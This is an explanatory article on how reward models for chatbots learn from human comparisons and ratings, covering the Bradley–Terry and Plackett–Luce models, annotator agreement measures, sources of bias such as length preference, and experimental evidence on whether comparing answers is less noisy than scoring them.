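# Systematic bias in reward models from rankings, ratings and loss weights

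## How a reward model learns from comparisons and from scores

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which predicts how people would judge that answer. Developers of AI chatbots train it on a limited number of human judgments, then use it in place of human judges to score the far larger number of answers that a chatbot produces during further training.

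OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then judged the language model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. The team then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards answers that score highly. The chatbot therefore picks up any consistent error in the reward, and this last step can amplify the error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when this step optimises strongly for the reward, even a small difference in reward between two answers can change the chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

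The human judgments come in two forms. A rating is an annotator's score for one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. A comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better, sometimes with a preference strength attached ("slightly better", "much better"). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same answers. Their annotators rated each answer on five-point scales, then picked one of six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. Neither form fully determines the other. For example, an annotator can give two answers a 3 for helpfulness and still prefer one of them.

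Most developers train on comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) repeats one common reason, that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. Another common reason is that annotators supposedly agree more about which answer is better than about what score an answer deserves. Whether comparisons also produce a more accurate reward depends on how training uses each kind of label.

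### From a win share to a reward

Training on comparisons needs an assumption that links choices to numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and answer A beats answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the reward $r$ is the natural logarithm of the strength, this becomes

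$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

The middle step divides top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$, and $\sigma$ is the usual name for the S-shaped logistic function that results. Turned around, the formula reads

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B,$$

so the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference of the two rewards.

Suppose 75 percent of judgments favour A. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, and the reward gap is ln 3, about 1.10. A 50 percent share gives a gap of zero, 90 percent gives 2.20 and 99 percent gives 4.60. The reward gap grows more from 90 to 99 percent than from 50 to 90.

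The loss follows from asking which rewards make the observed comparisons most probable. The probability of many independent comparisons is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, one comparison contributes

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

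and the pairwise loss is the average of these terms over the data. The function $r$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes.

This loss is smallest when the gap between A and B is ln 3, or about 1.10. With a gap of $d$ and 75 of 100 judgments for A, the average loss is $-0.75\ln\sigma(d)-0.25\ln\sigma(-d)$. It is 0.693 at $d=0$, 0.562 at $d=1.10$ and 0.627 at $d=2$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.75$, which is zero only where the predicted share of judgments for A equals the observed share. The 25 judgments for B keep the gap from growing without limit. If all 100 had favoured A, a larger gap would always have lowered the loss, and there would be no minimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell,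 2023) adds a small penalty on large rewards to its analysis to deal with such cases.

Real data sets have far fewer than 100 labels per pair. Wang and colleagues sent each task to three to five annotators, and a reward model has to make up for the missing labels by treating similar answers alike. It also has to fit many win shares with few numbers. Ten answers to one prompt make 45 pairs, but only nine rewards are free once one is fixed as the starting point. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the reward gaps add up to 2 ln 3, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 90 percent of the time. If annotators instead prefer A to C only 80 percent of the time, or even prefer C, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of rewards fits all three win shares.

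Pukdee and colleagues analyze that case. Given enough data, minimizing the pairwise loss recovers the true win shares if some set of rewards can reproduce them. Otherwise, it gives the closest available fit, with closeness averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each was compared, so a pair that annotators judged ten times as often counts ten times as much. The people who assemble the data therefore weight the loss through how often they include each pair, even when the loss has no explicit weights.

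### No zero point

The pairwise loss depends on rewards only through differences. Add a constant $c$ to both answers and

$$(r_A+c)-(r_B+c)=r_A-r_B.$$

Adding the same constant to both answers' rewards does not change the loss, so rewards of 1.10 and 0 give the same loss as rewards of 101.10 and 100. The constant can differ between prompts, since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The data cannot determine it, so statisticians choose it by convention, for instance by requiring the rewards to sum to zero. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

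### Rankings

Annotators sometimes put several answers in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such a ranking by imagining that the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r_k}}.$$

For three answers with strengths 6, 3 and 1, the chance of that ranking is 6/10 times 3/4, or 45 percent. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into comparisons instead of using the full formula, and the split itself affects the loss.

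Fang and colleagues note that the model assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing one answer over another do not depend on what other answers are available. In the standard objection, a traveller is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and the operator adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If all three options have equal strength, the model cuts the car's chance of being first choice from a half to a third, though nothing about the car has changed. Near-duplicate answers to a prompt create the same problem.

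### Ratings and squared error

A regression reward model skips all of this and predicts the rating itself. If an annotator gave answer $y$ the score $s$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2,$$

again averaged over the data. The best single prediction for an answer is its mean rating: scores of 5, 5, 4 and 2 lead to a reward of 4. Adding a constant to every reward now changes the loss, because the rating scale supplies the zero point that comparisons lack. The price is that squared error takes the scale at face value. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and one annotator's 4 as equal to another's.

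A model that predicts ratings well will also order answers well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a bound on the rate of misordered pairs that falls as the squared error of the predicted ratings falls. But a model can order answers well without predicting their ratings well. For example, rewards of 101.10 and 100 could order two answers perfectly but be useless as predictions on a five-point scale.

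### Measuring agreement

Claims that annotators agree more on one kind of label than on another need a measure of agreement. Suppose three annotators rate the same ten answers from 1 (poor) to 3 (good):

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

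Raw agreement is the share of items that two raters label identically. Ann and Ben match on six answers out of ten, so their raw agreement is 0.60. Ann and Cara's is also 0.60.

Some of those matches would happen by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. All three annotators gave three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would match with probability 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34. Kappa is therefore 0.26/0.66, or 0.39, for both pairs.

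But Ben's labels are never more than one point from Ann's, while Cara twice chooses the opposite end of the scale from Ann. Weighted kappa reflects this difference by counting large disagreements more heavily. The common quadratic version is one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between two annotators' labels to the average squared gap expected by chance. The chance gap is 1.2 for both pairs. Ann and Ben's average squared gap is 0.4, so their weighted kappa is 0.67, while Ann and Cara's gap is 1.0, so theirs is 0.17. Wang and colleagues used the quadratic version on their graded comparisons and got 0.489 from the raw labels.

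"Chance" has more than one definition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces. Kappa is 0.70 if chance means a fair coin and 0.69 if it means each doctor's own rate of calling traces abnormal, a trivial difference. The number of options matters a good deal, however, so raw agreement on comparisons can't be compared directly with raw agreement on ratings. Agreement of 75 percent gives a kappa of 0.50 on a two-way choice, where a coin toss would yield 50 percent agreement, but 0.69 on a five-point scale whose points are equally popular.

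Agreement between annotators is also different from win share. If 75 percent of annotators prefer A, two annotators picked at random will make the same choice with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent. So agreement can be modest even when there is a clear majority and a Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. High agreement does not make labels correct, because annotators who share a prejudice will agree on labels that reflect it.

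### Random error and three kinds of bias

Random error is a slip with no preferred direction, such as a wrong click or a moment's inattention. Its main effect is scatter. If the true win share is 75 percent and a pair has only four labels, A fails to get a majority about a quarter of the time; with 100 labels that almost never happens. Slips also shrink the reward gap, however many labels are collected. If annotators press the wrong button one time in ten, whichever answer they prefer, a 75 percent share becomes 70 percent and the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85, but the order of the answers stays the same.

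Three other kinds of error push the reward in a consistent direction.

Label bias is a consistent difference between annotators' labels and the quality they were asked to judge. For example, annotators asked which answer is more accurate may keep choosing the longer one. In *Preference Data*, Lambert lists length as a known source of bias, along with formatting, flattery of the user, and the opening words of an answer.

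Estimation bias is the gap that remains, even with unlimited data, between the learned reward and the reward that generated the labels. For example, if longer answers usually win in a data set, a reward model whose only input is length would give a short answer a low score even if every annotator preferred it.

The pooling effect is the compromise that results when a single reward is fitted to annotators who want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. These users vote down information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to withhold it from the few who need it.

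The pooling effect is easy to confuse with estimation bias, but an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows the difference. In it, 70 percent of people value answer A one unit of reward more than B, and the other 30 percent value it ten units less. On average, A is worse by 2.3 units. But the first group chooses A 73 percent of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins 51 percent of the pooled comparisons. Minimizing the pairwise loss reproduces that share exactly and gives A a slightly higher reward than B. The estimation is correct, but A ranks higher because pooling the choices discards how strongly the minority prefers B.

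Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct any of the three biases. It reduces random error in the reward model's scores, but the scores still converge on the same wrong values.

Adding annotators reduces label bias that is particular to individuals, such as one person's preference for bullet points, but not bias that most people share, such as a preference for longer answers. Recruiting different people changes whose preferences the reward reflects, but the reward is still a compromise among them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure reflected a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. Collecting several judgments from each person and keeping them grouped by annotator helps more. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that single comparisons cannot reveal what types of annotator a population contains, and that rankings of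 three or more answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe related results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions.

Changing the loss is the most promising remedy for the pooling effect, but it has limits. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that squared-error regression on people's utilities converges to the population average, which the pairwise loss missed in the 70–30 example. This assumes that people report their utilities on a common scale, which may not be true of real ratings. Aouad and colleagues still use comparisons, but replace the pairwise loss with one that counts only whether the reward orders each pair correctly. It recovers the order of the average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real users, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from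 12 to 8 percent. In the 70–30 example, the deviations are not symmetric, and the new loss would still pick A because the majority prefers it. No loss based on comparisons can fix this in general because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations can produce identical win shares but have different average utilities.

The reward model is often the first thing to change to reduce estimation bias. Halpern and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, training with any convex loss of the usual kind, including the pairwise loss, can produce a reward that scores one answer above another that every annotator prefers. When each answer's reward can be set independently, the pairwise loss never reverses a unanimous preference.

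Label bias is the hardest of the three to correct through the loss, because a biased label looks like any other. Correcting it takes someone who knows, independently of the labels, that length, for example, should not count, and who can measure it. Accordingly, Lambert finds wordiness and formatting easier to detect and reduce in training than flattery, which has no such measure.

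## The argument that people agree on order more than on scores

Developers who train on comparisons usually defend the choice by claiming that people agree more on how to rank texts than on how to score them. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introductory guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gives the standard version of this argument. It says that because people's values differ, the scores they give to texts are "uncalibrated and noisy", and that rankings make a cleaner data set.

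The argument has four steps: annotators use a rating scale differently, an ordering removes those differences, comparing two answers is less error-prone than scoring them, and comparisons therefore give a better reward model. Each step needs its own evidence, and the guide's wording blurs two of them. An ordering removes the difference between a strict annotator and a lenient one. But "differing values" would normally mean that one annotator values brevity and another detail, and those two will also order the answers differently.

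### Thurstone's law

The idea of building a scale out of comparisons goes back to the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that a person's impression of a thing, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample, fluctuates from one occasion to the next. On each occasion the person prefers whichever of two samples makes the better impression at that moment. The distance between the samples then follows from how often each one wins:

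$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the samples' positions on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impression of each sample fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations. $x_{12}$ is the win share converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. A 75 percent share gives $x_{12} = 0.67$, so if both fluctuations equal 1 and are uncorrelated, the samples lie 0.95 apart. This is the Bradley–Terry calculation with a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

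Thurstone stated the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times and is not allowed to answer "equal". He thought the law could safely be extended to a group as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the samples, which is an early warning about the pooling effect.

Later writers often credit Thurstone with more than this. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites his 1927 paper for the observation that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they can score one. Thurstone never contrasts comparisons with scores in that paper, but his term $r$, the correlation between the two impressions, does give a reason why comparisons might be more accurate. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, and the shared error cancels when the observer compares them. If both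 impressions fluctuate equally, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, which is smaller than the variance of a single impression when $r$ exceeds 0.5. But Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, and thought it reasonable to set $r$ to zero for complex things like handwriting. At $r=0$ the difference fluctuates more than either impression alone. The law therefore gives no general reason to expect less error from comparisons.

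### Strict and lenient annotators

Suppose Ann and Ben rate three answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two raters rank the answers in the same order, but they never give the same answer the same score. Their raw agreement is zero, their kappa is −0.125, and their weighted kappa is only 0.25.

Ben's strictness does no harm if he and Ann both rate every answer. The average scores are then 4, 3 and 2, in the right order and with the right gaps. But his strictness can reverse the order if they rate different answers. If Ann rates only R and Ben rates only Q, R gets a 3 and Q gets a 2, and a regression reward model learns to score R higher even though both annotators prefer Q.

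Whether this is bias or noise depends on who rates what. Suppose a coin flip decides which answer Ann rates, and Ben rates the other. Half the time R leads by one point, as above. The other half, Ann gives Q a 4, Ben gives R a 1, and Q leads by three. On average Q leads by one point, which is the true gap, so under random assignment Ben's strictness only adds noise, which more labels reduce. If Ben instead always rates one chatbot's answers and Ann always rates another's, his strictness biases the scores in favour of the chatbot Ann rates.

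Subtracting each annotator's mean score is a simpler fix than using comparisons. Ann's mean is 4 and Ben's is 2, so both sets of scores become 1, 0 and −1. Ann's R is now −1 and Ben's Q is 0, so Q correctly ranks above R.

The correction works only if each annotator has scored enough answers. If Ann had rated only R and Ben only Q, both answers would end up at exactly zero, because the correction would have removed their quality along with the annotators' habits. Suppose the true quality of answers varies with a standard deviation of one point and annotators receive answers at random. After $n$ answers, an annotator's mean differs from their true level of strictness by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 0.32 after ten answers and 0.10 after a hundred. It helps a great deal if annotators rate some of the same answers. If Ann rates Q and R while Ben rates P and Q, their scores for Q alone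 (4 and 2) are enough to measure the two-point difference in strictness, and a model with one term per answer and one per annotator recovers the full order and all the gaps.

Annotators' scores can differ by more than a constant shift. Some annotators spread their scores more widely, which dividing by each person's standard deviation can correct. Others keep a 5 for flawless answers and give nearly everything else a 4, and correcting for shift and spread doesn't undo that. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores as programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful". They suggest this happens because the corrections are too simple for reviewers' real habits and because each reviewer gives few scores. An annotator who works on AI answers for weeks supplies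 far more data than a conference reviewer who scores a few papers, so Langford's experience may not apply to annotators.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, warn that an artwork's average rating mixes its quality with differences in how annotators use the scale. They had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories.

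Zhao and colleagues found that experts agreed more on the order of paintings when they compared them than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. Differences in strictness can't explain this gap, because W depends only on the order of the paintings. Ties probably explain some of it, as each expert had only five scores to spread over 50 paintings. The number of judgments could explain more, since each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings on each aspect of quality. However, the team reports that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalised the number of judgments. Comparing therefore seems to have been less noisy than rating for these experts.

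### Noise in comparisons and in scores

There is a mathematical objection to that conclusion. We can work out from Ann's scores of 5, 4 and 3 that she prefers P to Q and Q to R, but we can't recover the scores from that order. Any method that uses the order could start from the scores and compute the order first, so the best method for scores must be at least as good as the best method for orderings derived from them. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

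The inequality does apply to developers who collect ratings and convert them to comparisons. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training with human feedback, gives the example of UltraFeedback, a public data set that pairs highly rated answers with lower-rated ones. Such a data set keeps the errors in the ratings but discards the size of the gaps between them. It avoids the effect of some judges being stricter than others only if the same judge scored both answers in a pair. Comparisons that people make directly are instead new judgments with their own errors, which may be smaller.

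Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) published an expanded paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Each of the seven tasks had 100 workers, who earned 20 cents apiece. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. Workers estimated the share of a box that a circle filled, people's ages from photographs, distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the pitch of piano notes. They also judged advertising taglines for a product and the relevance of images to the search query "Internet".

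To put the two versions on an equal footing, the researchers turned each worker's numbers into orderings by comparing consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error. For the first five tasks, error means the share of wrong orderings. Taglines and relevance have no correct answer, so there it means the share of orderings on which workers disagreed with each other. Both papers report these figures, and they don't always match:

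| Task | Comparisons, 2014 | Scores, 2014 | Comparisons, 2015 | Scores, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle area | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Age | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| City distance | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Image relevance | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Direct comparisons had lower error than scores in all seven tasks in 2014 and in six of seven in 2015. They were also faster, and in the 2015 figures the median worker needed 44 to 73 percent of the time that scoring took. Each ordering came from a single worker's answers, so differences in strictness between workers did not affect the result. It is therefore direct evidence on whether comparing is less error-prone.

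The support is uneven, though. The big advantages are in perceptual tasks, such as judging circles and piano notes. Judging taglines and image relevance is most like judging AI answers, and the gap in those tasks is never more than five points. The tagline gap changes sign between the two papers, and with about 50 workers on each side, a two-point gap could easily be chance.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared two ways of having people judge how positive or negative words and phrases were. Picking the most and least positive item from a small set gave more reliable results than using a rating scale, for the same number of annotations.

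### When less noise is enough

A comparison can be more accurate than a score and still be less useful, because it yields only one of two answers. Shah and colleagues worked out how much less noise would make up for this. Suppose there are $d$ items, with true qualities between $-B$ and $B$, and a budget of $n$ judgments spread evenly. A score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. Each item receives $n/d$ scores, so the average of those scores has an expected squared error of

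$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

A comparison follows the simplest case of Thurstone's law. The annotator perceives the difference between two qualities plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and reports only which item seems better. For the best possible method, facing the least favourable qualities, the error per item then lies between

$$b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n},$$

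where the factors $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend only on $\sigma$ and $B$. The term $d/n$ appears everywhere and cancels. Comparisons give the lower error if $b_u\sigma^2<\sigma_c^2$, and scores do if $b_\ell\sigma^2>\sigma_c^2$. Neither the number of items nor the number of judgments matters, once there are enough judgments for the bounds to apply.

The theorem is a weak rule for choosing between scores and comparisons because its two thresholds are so far apart. In the 2014 paper, $b_u$ is $5/\kappa^2$ and $b_\ell$ is $0.0008\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the chance that an item of the highest possible quality beats one of the lowest, times the chance that it loses. $\kappa$ is at most 1/4. Even at that value, the theorem guarantees that comparisons do better only when scores have 80 times the variance of comparisons, and that scores do better only when their variance is 5,000 times smaller than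 that of comparisons. Practically every real case falls between these thresholds. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the constants need tightening.

For just two answers, standard formulas give a more exact boundary. If the answers are almost equally good, $n$ comparisons measure the gap between them with a variance of about $1.57\sigma^2/n$. An annotator who reads the same amount of text can instead give $2n$ scores, $n$ for each answer, which measure the gap with a variance of $2\sigma_c^2/n$. Comparisons are therefore more precise if $\sigma^2$ is below about $1.27\sigma_c^2$. If one answer leads by $2\sigma$, and so wins 98 percent of the time, the variance from comparisons rises to about $7.6\sigma^2/n$, and they are more precise only if $\sigma^2$ is below about $0.26\sigma_c^2$. Comparisons are thus better for separating close answers than for measuring how far ahead a clear winner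 is.

The crowdsourcing data roughly fit this picture. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values for three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave the better order in all three. The researchers attribute the spelling result to similar noise in the two formats, but the revised figures weaken that explanation. In the 2015 table, the formats differ in noise by only three points for distances and two for spelling, yet comparisons halve the error for distances. Perhaps a few wild guesses in miles distorted the five-person averages.

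They advise collecting a few judgments of each kind on items whose true values are known, measuring both noise levels, and using the bounds to choose between the two kinds. The constants in the bounds are so loose, though, that the bounds will seldom show which kind is better.

### Scores nobody can calibrate

Nihar Shah, who led those experiments, later proved with Wang that scores can contain useful information that their ordering loses. They allowed each reviewer to distort the scale in any way, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the reviewer always gave a better item a higher score. Many researchers had believed that only the ordering was usable under those conditions.

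In the simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. No reviewer compares the items, so a method that uses only orderings has to guess at random which is better. Choosing the item with the higher score may do no better. If one reviewer's scores always exceed the other's, this method always picks the item that reviewer was assigned, whichever item is better.

Wang and Shah choose the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap $g$ between the scores, for example

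$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{1+g}\right).$$

The example of Ann and Ben shows why this works. If Ann rates R and Ben rates Q, R scores 3 and Q scores 2, and the rule picks Q, the better item, with probability 0.25. If Ann rates Q and Ben rates R, Q scores 4 and R scores 1, and the rule picks Q with probability 0.875. Overall, the rule is right 56 percent of the time, while always trusting the higher score is right 50 percent of the time. The rule does better because a lenient reviewer creates a larger lead when rating the better item than when rating the worse one. Using the rule doesn't require knowing who is lenient.

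The result extends to longer rankings. When each reviewer scores a random pair of items and every true ranking is equally likely in advance, a similar method that uses the scores recovers the exact ranking more often than any method that uses only orderings.

Several assumptions limit what this means for reward models. Assignment must be random, and each reviewer's scores must match the order in which that reviewer would rank the items. The main proofs also assume no random error, although an extension allows for it in the two-item case. Scores must rise strictly with quality, which a five-point scale violates whenever two unequal answers both get a 3. In the two-item case, the rule is then guaranteed only to do no worse than a coin toss.

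The guarantee also depends on the rule being randomised. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee an improvement over guessing in the two-item case, and that choosing by mean or median score can't guarantee one however many reviewers there are. Squared-error regression predicts mean scores, so it doesn't inherit the guarantee. Guarding against the worst distortions also makes the randomised rule less accurate when there are none. In a simulation with perfectly calibrated reviewers, it made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, while choosing the higher score would have made none. Wang and Shah's result refutes the claim that uncalibrated scores are worthless beyond their order, but it doesn't provide a better way to train reward models.

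Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourced tasks, where a person's scores may contradict their rankings and rankings are often easier to give. Whether annotating AI answers counts as such a task depends on how carefully people read.

### What long answers require

When some annotators score more strictly than others, comparisons have an advantage over scores only if nobody can correct for the difference. Correction is harder with long answers because each annotator rates fewer of them in a day. A project can still measure strictness if it records who gave each score and has everyone rate a common batch, and comparisons then lose most of this advantage.

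An ordering removes the differences between annotators only if one person reads both answers and different people care about the same things. The second condition is less likely to hold when answers are long. Two annotators may agree that one answer is more accurate and the other more complete, and still disagree on which is better. Asking how strongly annotators prefer an answer also reintroduces a rating scale. Lambert notes that annotators for early versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, where one person's slight preference can be another's strong one. Converting win shares into reward gaps also assumes that impressions of all answers vary equally. Thurstone warned that this assumption "should not be made without experimental test", and readers' impressions of a long, uneven answer probably vary more than their impressions of a short factual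 one.

The argument also requires comparing to be easier than scoring when the items are long, because a worker can compare two circles at a glance but has to read two legal memos. The best evidence on this comes from Yang and colleagues, who had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, then checked how well the lawyers recovered the intended order. On each task, a lawyer either compared the three documents in pairs or scored each one against a detailed checklist. Comparisons matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, and checklist scores did so 54.2 percent of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and a score took 4.73. The checklists may partly explain the scores' lower agreement with the intended order, since documents of different quality got the same points on about three-quarters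 of the individual criteria, and a single overall rating might have done better.

Comparisons produce a better reward model only if their remaining errors don't all lean in the same direction. In the legal study, the better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker ones to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounts for about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over chance, assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it. Without that share, the comparisons' success rate would fall from 66.9 to about 56 percent, close to the checklists' 54.2, though length may have affected the checklist scores too. Longer legal work can be better because it covers more, so some of the lawyers' preference for length may be sound judgment. But if they were using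 length as a shortcut, a reward model trained on their comparisons would learn to reward length.

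## What measured agreement shows

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who supplied no training data, and its members agreed on 77.3 percent. Researchers on an earlier text summarisation project agreed with each other on 73 percent. Screening can't explain the second group's higher agreement, because only the first group had to pass a test before starting work.

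To see what 72.6 percent implies, suppose each annotator independently picks the better of two answers with probability $p$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726,$$

which gives $p\approx0.84$. Each annotator would then pick the worse answer about one time in six. The second group's 77.3 percent gives 0.87.

This calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that 45 percent of pairs are so clear that everyone picks the better answer, and the rest are so close that everyone chooses at random. Agreement and the average chance of picking the better answer are then both about 73 percent. Other mixtures fall in between, provided annotators never do worse than chance, so 0.84 is the highest average chance consistent with the measured agreement. "Better" here means only the answer that most annotators would pick.

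InstructGPT's reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. It was right 72.4 percent of the time for labellers whose data it had trained on, and 69.6 percent for labellers left out of its training.

Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63 percent agreement between researchers and annotators, and found that 50 online participants matched the existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time.

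All these figures are for comparisons only. To find out whether people agree less on scores, researchers need annotators to both compare and score the same answers.

### The same people using both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran that test on 720 items from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item was a conversation with two possible answers. The 33 annotators came from a graduate course in computer science and had an hour's training. They rated single answers from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they compared the same answers in pairs, choosing A, B or neither and marking whether the preferred answer was a little or much better. Two annotators judged each item in each format. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

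Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned the ratings into preferences to compare the formats directly. They counted the higher-rated answer as preferred and equal ratings as no preference.

| Agreement between two annotators | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the original scale | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Identical preference (A, B or neither) | 59% | 54% |
| No outright contradiction (A against B) | 81% | 86% |
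| Weighted kappa on the preference | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The apparent advantage for scores in the top row rests on comparing two different tasks. Two annotators can agree that both answers to a prompt are terrible, which raises kappa for scores without showing which answer is better. The other rows measure agreement only on the order of the two answers, and there the formats are nearly equal. Comparisons produced more identical preferences, while scores produced fewer contradictions. With 720 pairs, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the gap between 0.38 and 0.40 could easily be due to chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than individual scores.

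Annotators' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings 60 percent of the time, which is moderate agreement (weighted kappa 0.50). On the full data, this is stronger than the agreement between annotators within one format (0.38 and 0.40). Dsouza and Kovatchev describe it as weaker, but that is true only after they remove the items on which annotators disagreed most, which is bound to raise agreement between annotators. They infer that the two formats may measure different things. However, no annotator repeated the task in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch.

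The items on which annotators disagreed provide better evidence. About 10 percent of ratings and 13 percent of comparisons had labels three or more points apart, and these two sets of items overlapped by only a quarter. If some answers were just hard to judge, the overlap should be larger. But with two annotators per item, chance strongly affects which items end up in each set.

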